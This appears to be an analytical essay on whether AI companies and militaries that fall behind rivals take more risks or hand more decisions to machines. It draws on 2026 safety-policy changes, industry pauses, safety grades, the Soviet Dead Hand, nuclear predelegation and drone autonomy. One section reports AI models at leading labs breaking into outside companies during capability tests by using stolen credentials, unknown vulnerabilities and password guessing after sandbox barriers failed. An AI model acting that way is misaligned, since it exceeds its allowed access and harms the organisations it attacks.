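Some developers' safety rules address competitors, which shows how those developers expected to behave if they fell behind. OpenAI's 2018 charter concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

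In the language of the race models, OpenAI was promising low enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough, so it could easily have avoided keeping the promise. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the company's approach again in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but he does not repeat the promise to stop competing.

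OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's rules for testing and releasing dangerous models. Since April 2025, it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements, and potentially loosen them, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that companies grade their own compliance with rules like these and can rewrite them at will.

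A rival's conduct triggers this clause, whatever OpenAI's own position. OpenAI could use it while in first place, in response to a careless release by a company in fifth. The volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race also responded more to a rival's last move than to their own position.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, no longer requires a pause when Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

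Of all these documents, version 3.0 comes closest to stating the claim as company policy, since it allows Anthropic to take a risk when it is behind that it would have to refuse when well ahead. It also matches the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described, in which the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. But Anthropic's motive is to keep up, and its argument contains no sign that it wants less predictable results.

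In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments. Its evaluators called this "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). FLI was most concerned about "red lines", the levels of risk at which the companies had said they would stop development. It feared that companies that weaken or drop these lines put pressure on others to lower their standards too, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also described companies retreating from a promise to release systems only with sufficient safeguards.

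The objection is strongest when the leading companies are close together. If every developer promised to pause only when it had a significant lead, and none had one, nobody would have to pause. Anthropic would presumably reply that a promise to pause unilaterally doesn't help either if the others ignore it.

Three of the four companies that FLI named were at or near the front of the race, which doesn't fit the claim that it is followers who drop safeguards. But a company can't weaken a red line it never set, so counting weakened promises makes the companies that promised the most look worst.

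### Break-ins by the leaders' own AI

The best-known failures of oversight in 2026 also happened mostly at leading companies. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini had got into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists these incidents and one at Meta, a follower, whose Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access.

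The worst known incidents happened at leading companies, which counts against the claim that followers take more chances with AI, but only slightly, because leaders have more opportunities for this kind of accident. Anthropic found its three cases by going through 141,000 test runs. An equally careless follower that ran a tenth as many tests could expect 0.3 such cases and would have about a 74% chance of having none. Its models might also be too weak to break into anything. Or it might have had incidents that went unreported because it never searched its records or no newspaper asked about them.

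The incidents don't look like gambles either. They happened during tests of what the AI could do, when the barriers meant to keep it away from real targets failed. Isolating a test badly gives a company no advantage over its rivals, so haste or carelessness is the more likely explanation.

Leaders have also handed a lot of ordinary work to AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers think much of the increase came from AI's help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company with the best AI system gains the most from delegating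 to it, so risk-taking isn't needed to explain why leaders delegate more.

Reviewing that work is probably getting harder for the leading developers. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, points out that the newest models reveal less about how they reach their answers, and that thousands of partly autonomous agents are very difficult to check in real time. She also describes pressure from investors, who expect steadily better models in return for enormous spending. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are ahead, face at least as much of this pressure as the companies behind them.

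### Who slowed down in the autumn of 2026

From August 2026, two of the leaders delayed their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace across the industry. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing so quickly since the summer that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up.

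On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei gave two main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment (getting the model to behave as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced.

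Some of this is the extra oversight we would expect from a leader, given the two-fund example. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable models, so that people can study it first. The wait doesn't apply to safety research.

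That rule limits delegation directly, but only slightly. If a company produced such a model every 100 days, the newest one would be unavailable for this research 14% of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At the same pace, the newest model would then be unavailable most of the time.

Hours after Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how far superintelligent AI surpasses people in ability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

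OpenAI plans to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, so that others can follow its progress. Rivals that can see each other's progress find it easier to slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. But according to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

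Other companies don't fit neatly into a pattern of cautious leaders and reckless followers:

- **Google** was also near the front, and it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.
- **Meta** was further behind. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, but he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.
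- **xAI** was behind too, yet its head, Elon Musk, supported Amodei's call. Supporting it cost him nothing, and a follower has every reason to want the leader to wait.

OpenAI's pauses also came after its AI had broken into another company, much as Uber put the second operator back in its cars after the crash in Tempe. An accident may make a company more careful whether it is ahead or behind. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of how leaders behave, provided Amodei is right that no incident prompted it, though Anthropic had reported break-ins of its own in July.

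### Do leaders slow down to keep their lead?

A less flattering explanation is that the pauses protect the leaders' position. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) argues that a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports might stop smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. A pause could also postpone stricter laws and give the companies time to make money from their existing models.

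Whether a pause protects a lead depends on who else pauses. Suppose that a leader is three months ahead of its rival in reaching some goal, and that each side's arrival date has a spread of two months. The leader's chance of arriving first would be:

| What the companies do | Leader arrives first |
|---|---|
| Neither waits | 86% |
| Only the leader waits six weeks | 70% |
| Only the leader waits, and its own date becomes certain | 77% |
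| Both wait six weeks | 86% |

A leader that waits alone gives up half its lead, and becoming more predictable doesn't make up for that loss. In this example, a leader that cared only about arriving first would wait alone only if doing so removed a risk of about 18% or more of being forced out of the race, such as by a ban on its models. If everyone waits, the order stays the same and the leader loses nothing.

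Anthropic was the only company to wait, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Waiting was also more cautious than version 3.0 of the company's policy seems to require, since a lead of a few months at most is hardly secure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

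Anthropic, for example, held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic did not choose all of this delay. It gave Mythos to a few trusted organisations in April, and from 12 to 30 June the US government stopped it from releasing the model to foreigners, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

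Part of the November delay protects Anthropic's lead. A rival that obtained stolen weights for the new model would catch up at once, without paying to train it. Better security therefore serves both the public and the company. Better alignment may too, but how it would help Anthropic's rank is less obvious.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. The company continued its smaller-scale research and released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or will be able to confirm when pretraining begins. It adds that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

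Even so, the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, which is some evidence that the company saw such measures as a competitive disadvantage.

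Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the listing, but the rise is weak evidence of what the delay was worth. Investors could already have read about a delay in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to them.

Laws that bind every developer would protect a lead better than a voluntary delay, so Amodei's proposals are a fairer test of this explanation than the delay. They provide mixed evidence. He supports tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese followers, and the cost of mandatory testing would probably burden a small company more than a large one. But a waiting period like Anthropic's applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a follower whose newest model just matched the leader's could use it immediately and close the gap.

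Since 2025, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules written in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. According to UA.News' summary, he argues that companies capture regulators slowly and mostly in private, whereas the public is watching AI closely and distrusts the industry.

State laws offer one way to judge between them. A company that wanted light rules would usually want a single federal law that stopped states from going further. Amodei opposes that in most areas, and he wants developers to remain liable for harm even if they comply with federal rules. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. But in October a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked, and one of its main lobbyists promised to revise the provisions on federal and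 state law. The company's position may therefore partly reflect public criticism.

The companies may also have slowed down for political reasons unrelated to their rank. The Democrats had just won large victories in the midterm elections, which made safety laws more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company that expects regulation has a reason to adopt some of it early and to influence the rest. Competition law may also help explain why the companies slowed down separately. The authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

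Developers' promises of outside oversight are easier to check than their motives. In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Thezvi praises the commitment but writes that neither company has fully kept it, because both have intellectual property to hide. Leaders may be more willing than followers to promise oversight, but they also have more valuable secrets to keep from evaluators.

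### Safety grades and standing

FLI's index allows a comparison across more companies. In July 2026 seven researchers and governance experts graded nine developers on matters such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, using public data and information from the companies. The published reports give these grades:

| Developer | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
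| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

The other two, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, are Chinese, and both finished in the bottom half. Amodei puts Chinese models up to 6 to 12 months behind American ones. The three companies generally regarded as leading took the top three places. The order at the top is less clear. Google says its Gemini 4 Neon ranked first in the November edition of an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but Google's safety grade was below Anthropic's.

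If grades had nothing to do with standing, the three front-runners would fill the top three places only once in 84 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. But the companies behind also differ from the leaders in other ways. Three are Chinese, and several publish models that anyone can download and modify. Mistral, which came last, said that the index didn't suit this way of developing AI. Among the five American companies alone, the same pattern would arise by chance one time in ten, which is weak evidence.

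The grades also partly reflect how much a company tells FLI. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not respond to its survey. A company that reviews its systems carefully may get a poor grade if it discloses little, and one that publishes long safety reports may do well without stopping anything dangerous.

A real connection between grades and standing could still have any of three causes, and the grades would look the same in each case. Being behind might make companies careless, as claimed. Leaders earn more, so they can afford a larger safety staff. Caution might also help a company get ahead. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and since AI companies compete hard for talent, this would improve its models too.

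Changes over time are more informative than a single set of grades, but there are few of them. In the July index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Both were followers, so being behind doesn't determine whether a company rises or falls. These movements are hard to interpret, though, because a company's rank also depends on how the others did, and FLI added Mistral to the list that month.

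Some developers, like the weightlifters, have been both ahead and behind. OpenAI was ahead in text-generating AI in 2019, when it hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2 because of a worry that Altman now calls misplaced. Google kept its chatbots from the public until ChatGPT overtook it, then sped up its reviews. This fits the claim, but by late 2026 Google had caught up and was releasing a new frontier model about every week or two. Google may have sped up its reviews because it had fallen behind, but it may equally have done so because ChatGPT had created a market in which every developer, including those in front, had a reason to move faster.

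## Whether weaker militaries delegate more to machines

A ruler who is losing a war has a strong reason to gamble, because he or she may lose office, liberty or life, whereas a company that falls behind loses money. Armed forces also have longer experience than any AI company in deciding when a weapon or an officer may act without further approval.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political scientists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for rulers who keep fighting a failing war in the hope of an unlikely victory that would keep them in power. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explain this as a conflict of interest between a head of state and the public. The public knows far less than the head of state about how a foreign war is going, so it judges mainly by the result. A ruler who will lose power after any defeat has no personal reason to prefer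 a small defeat to a large one.

Suppose that a country can accept poor peace terms now, or launch an offensive with a 25% chance of victory and a 75% chance of crushing defeat. These invented values show who would choose what:

| | Victory | Poor peace terms | Crushing defeat | Average value of the offensive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 100 | 40 | 0 | 25 | Peace |
| A ruler who falls after any defeat | 100 | 0 | 0 | 25 | Offensive |
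| A ruler who can retire safely after a peace | 100 | 30 | 0 | 25 | Peace |

In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) used this logic to predict which governments would gamble. Democratic politicians who lose a war usually lose office but keep their freedom, and dictators can often survive a modest defeat by repressing their opponents. Rulers of regimes in between face prison, exile or death whether the defeat is small or large, so they have the most reason to keep fighting.

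Germany in the First World War is one of Goemans's main cases. By the end of 1916 a British blockade was causing serious food shortages in Germany, whose enemies had more men and money. Germany had promised the United States that its submarines would warn merchant ships before sinking them. In December the head of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, proposed ending the warnings. He calculated that submarines could then sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared that the United States would join the war and called the plan Germany's last card. The Kaiser approved it in January 1917, and the United States declared war in April.

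In this case, a follower dropped a safeguard to win, and much of the harm fell on neutral sailors. But Holtzendorff presented the move as likely to succeed, promising the Kaiser that no American soldier would land on the Continent. Like Boeing's managers, he may have badly underestimated the risk. No one handed the decision to a machine, either. A ruler fighting for survival may want more personal control over the war, and automation would then appeal only if it provided that control.

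### What the Soviet Dead Hand automated

The best-known example of military delegation to a machine is Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack after an American strike had killed the country's rulers. Its other name is Dead Hand. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe roughly these steps:

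1. People switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff. If it can, and between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down.
4. If the line is dead, the system gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They can launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the remaining missiles.

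On this account, Perimeter automated the judgement that an attack had happened and that nobody senior was left to respond. People still switched it on and decided whether to launch, but that decision moved from the country's rulers to whoever was on shift.

Former Soviet officers disagree about whether a person had to make the final decision to launch. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, said in a 1992 interview that nobody needed to push a button, but that the system was switched off and was only for use in a crisis. His remarks come from a summary based on notes, published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Valery Yarynich, who had visited the bunkers, described a handful of duty officers who might have to decide, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Horowitz and colleagues cite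 other officials who said that the Soviet Union had investigated such a system but never put it into service.

Korobushin attributed the system to fear. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, he had believed that the United States was willing and able to strike first. Others shared this fear to varying degrees. From 1981, the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack, according to a speech by its chairman published by the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute.

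But Korobushin thought the Soviet Union was stronger in some respects. He said that it would have crushed NATO in a conventional war in Europe, that its missile silos were better protected than American ones, and that in 1977 it had developed a launch system similar to the one in America's flying command posts, but better. The Soviet Union therefore seems to have automated its response because it feared losing its rulers in a surprise attack, which a country can fear even when it has as many weapons as its rival.

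Perimeter may even have made Soviet rulers less hasty. Horowitz and colleagues cite former officers who said its purpose was to relieve the pressure to launch at once on an uncertain warning. Suppose a ruler considers launching by mistake four times as bad as failing to retaliate against a real attack. Without Perimeter, the ruler should launch only if the warning is more than 80% likely to be true. If Perimeter makes waiting during a real attack only a tenth as bad, the threshold rises to about 98%.

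This would also explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich called the secrecy utter stupidity because a secret system can't deter anyone. Perimeter could also make a mistake. A report on accidental nuclear war for RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false signal from the system as one of three main ways such a war could begin.

Another Soviet system, a KGB computer program called VRYAN, came closer to recommending a gamble. It compared American and Soviet strength and was meant to warn the Kremlin when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to send it information that fitted their superiors' fears, so its results reinforced those fears. The belief that the country was falling behind was therefore partly a product of the software, though Soviet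 rulers did not act on that belief by attacking.

In 1983 a person corrected a machine's false alarm. A Soviet satellite warning system had reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the chance of a real attack was about even and reported a malfunction.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

The United States delegated too, but to officers. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without asking him first. The commander of American forces in Europe was one of them. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept the arrangement. Documents that the National Security Archive obtained show how it worked in the early 1960s:

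| Situation | What a commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | Destroy them with nuclear weapons without consulting the president |
| An attack on American forces abroad, when the president was out of reach or only emergency action could avert a catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
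| A Soviet strategic attack on the United States, when the president was out of reach | Order an attack on Soviet territory (Strategic Air Command only) |

In the last two situations, commanders first had to make every effort to reach the president that was consistent with preserving their forces.

The rule for forces abroad fits the idea that weakness encourages delegation. NATO expected to have fewer troops than the Soviet Union and its allies in a European war. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American forces in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the American commander could have used nuclear weapons first, according to the National Security Archive's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001).

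But the United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when Eisenhower approved the instructions, which also covered attacks on its own territory. His reason was that there might be no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. That problem would have existed however many troops NATO had.

Stafford and colleagues quote Eisenhower's worry about "something foolish down the chain of command". He also objected that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out". He repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions, let only six or seven commanders read them, and did not want those commanders to pass the authority down without his approval. He wanted the option to act quickly, but he also tried to make the results of delegating more predictable, which a trailing competitor seeking variance would have no reason to do.

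Delegating to an officer also differs from delegating to a machine because an officer can notice that a situation is not the one the president had in mind. Petrov distrusted his screen because of a gut feeling, which a computer would have had no rule to consider.

### States that doubt they could retaliate

Horowitz and colleagues draw a general prediction from the Soviet case. A nuclear power deters attack if it could still strike back after a rival's first strike. A country confident that it could do so gains little from automation and has good reason to avoid the accidents it could cause. A country that fears losing its weapons or command posts gains more, so it may accept more risk and automate its early warning, its choice of targets or the launch itself.

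The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the yearly chance of an attack is 1% multiplied by the chance that the victim could not retaliate, and that automation adds a 0.1% chance a year of an accidental launch:

| Country | Chance of retaliating without and with automation | Yearly risk of nuclear war without automation | Yearly risk with automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95%, 99% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
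| Fearful | 40%, 90% | 0.60% | 0.20% |

In this example, the confident country keeps its human controls and the fearful one automates. Automating lowers the fearful country's overall risk, so it resembles a household buying insurance more than a fund betting on unusual shares. But it also exposes its rival to a possible accidental launch. If the fearful country kept its system secret, as the Soviet Union did, its rival would be no less likely to attack, and the yearly risk would rise to 0.70%.

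Some of Russia's recent weapons fit the prediction, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed torpedo. President Vladimir Putin has described it as a response to American missile defences, which Russia fears could stop its missiles. But Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that Poseidon can choose its own target, and one naval analyst expects its navigation to be simple. A Russian general also said in 2012 that the country might have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The United States is building a bomber that can fly without a crew, but the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

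Fear can also lead a country to prefer one kind of error to another. American officials worry most about false alarms. According to research by Lora Saalman that Horowitz and colleagues cite, Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because the United States can strike quickly and they doubt their own warning systems. China is investing heavily in AI that might detect an attack sooner. A system that rarely misses an attack will usually give more false alarms, and both countries would suffer the consequences if China acted on one.

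There are several objections to the prediction, some of which Horowitz and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Fearful countries have other remedies.** They can hide missiles on submarines or lorries, put their forces on higher alert, or give officers advance orders as Eisenhower did. Weakness creates a need to act, but it doesn't require a machine.
- **Automation may fail when the country needs it.** Nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a learning system has no examples from which to learn. A system that works well in peacetime could also give its operators false confidence.
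- **The motive may be domestic.** A regime that fears a coup by its own officers might automate its weapons so that a few trusted people could control them. It might do this however strong it was abroad.
- **The fear may be mistaken.** Horowitz and colleagues doubt that fleets of underwater drones could soon track all of a rival's missile submarines. But a government that believes they can may automate anyway, just as an overconfident follower in a tournament may behave like a leader.

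In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such an agreement. Citing the political scientist James Johnson, they suggest that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. This prediction is plausible, but the only precedent they mention is the Soviet Perimeter system, which is an ambiguous case.

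### Threats that tie a ruler's hands

A state may also automate to make its threats more believable. A ruler who threatens nuclear war over a border dispute may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy both countries. If a machine would launch automatically, the ruler's reluctance would no longer prevent war. A threatened state that considers nuclear war 20 times as bad as giving way should resist if it thinks the chance of war is 2%, but give way if automation raises that estimate to 10%.

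In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warns NATO not to help. The researchers randomly varied whether the warning was vague, explicitly threatened nuclear war with people in control, or made the same threat with an automated system in control.

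Participants found both explicit threats more believable than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples provided some evidence that automation made an explicit threat more believable or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. The automated threat also had a drawback for the side making it, because it made members of the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did.

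The experiment varied the threat but not whether Russia was winning, so it can't show that weaker states gain more from automation. Horowitz and colleagues think a risk-tolerant state facing an enemy with stronger conventional forces might use automated threats to limit an attack. But a stronger state could do the same, and some American scholars proposed in 2019 that the United States build its own Dead Hand. Either side would struggle to prove that its software would launch. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state without such proof to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window.

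### What the public and soldiers think

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz reported two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

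Neither result requires the United States to be behind. Horowitz's American participants lived in the country with the world's most powerful armed forces, and a rival's weapons can make people want to catch up, match the rival or stay ahead. The effect is closer to Fernández Domingos and Han's race, where players copied a rival's last unsafe move, than to a competitor gambling because it is behind.

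Having lives at stake can make people more attached to human control, if a survey by Schneider and MacDonald is right. The survey, described by Horowitz and colleagues, covered controllers who direct air strikes in support of ground troops. They tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to remotely piloted drones, because they thought a pilot who shared the danger would perform better. Other military personnel dispute the result and say that troops are learning to trust drones.

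### Ukraine and China

Ukraine is fighting an enemy with more soldiers and equipment, so it is the clearest current case of a follower using military autonomy. In the most common form, a pilot flies a small attack drone by radio and selects a target, and software guides the drone only over the last few hundred metres.

The main reason is jamming. Both armies block the radio signals that drones need, and the signal is often weakest close to the target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it.

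Any army would want an improvement of that size. Russia, the larger side, also fits automatic guidance to some of its drones. Ukraine has an additional reason to use it because it has fewer soldiers, and the guidance lets each pilot destroy more targets. But in the tournament model, automatic guidance helps Ukraine catch up by raising its average result, and a single miss does little harm, so Ukraine would use it even if it were ahead.

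China's military has less combat experience than America's, and some of its writers hope that AI will let China overtake the United States instead of slowly catching up. Elsa Kania described this hope in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She also suggested that difficulty recruiting and training skilled people might make the Chinese military more willing to rely on machines.

Yet Chinese specialists also distrust the technology. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed Chinese-language articles in which defence experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not understand or trust. These experts want AI that works, whereas unreliability would be less of an objection if Chinese commanders wanted more variable outcomes. The articles are evidence of what the experts think, but not of how much review the Chinese military carries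 out.

### Delegation by the stronger side

The United States was far stronger than Iraq in 2003, but its Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft early in the war. Both times, people made the final decision to fire and trusted the radar system's mistaken signals. Horowitz and colleagues report that Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". The crews effectively gave up their oversight because they had little time to decide and too much confidence in the machine, and nothing suggests that they felt they were behind.

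Israel's war in Gaza raises the same issue on a larger scale. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the magazine, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check independently that each target met international law and the military's own rules.

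If the report is accurate, reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would have taken one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would have taken more than 6,000 hours. The number of targets can explain the short reviews, much as the number of code changes explained the decline of human review at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Israel was much stronger than its opponent, and most of the harm from a mistaken approval would have fallen on Palestinians.

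The United States has also made speed official policy. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Defense Department told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and set a goal of giving military users the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. President Trump says the United States is ahead of China in AI, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Fear of being overtaken seems to be enough to make the leading country hurry.

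Fear of a rival can persist after the rival is defeated. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1942 physicists on the project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Stafford and colleagues write that some concern remained until the first test. The United States carried out that test in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

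### Which explanation fits best

| Case | Was this side weaker? | Best-supported reason for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Dead Hand | Not in conventional forces in Europe, in Korobushin's view | Fear of losing its rulers in a first strike |
| Eisenhower's orders | In troops in Europe, but not in nuclear weapons | Lack of time or contact |
| Ukrainian drones | Yes | Jamming, and fewer soldiers |
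| Patriot batteries in 2003 | No | Little time, and trust in the machine |
| Israeli targeting, as reported | No | More targets than people could check carefully |
| US strategy of 2026 | No | Fear of being overtaken |

Time pressure and lost contact explain more of these cases than being behind does. Militaries delegate when the person who should decide can't be reached, can't react quickly enough or has too many decisions to make. A shortage of personnel makes the last problem worse, and can affect a strong army attacking many targets as well as a weak one. Fear of being overtaken explains national strategies better than it explains decisions in a bunker or at a missile battery.

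Being behind still matters indirectly, because a weaker state is more likely to have too few people and to fear that an attack will cut off its commanders. These six cases are only the famous ones, so they can't show how often weaker militaries delegate. But the drones in Ukraine provide a small test of why they do. Since 2024 both armies have also used drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio signals can't jam. The cable adds weight and can snag, but it lets the pilot steer all the way to the target. The outnumbered Ukrainian army keeps a human pilot where the cable can maintain contact with the drone.
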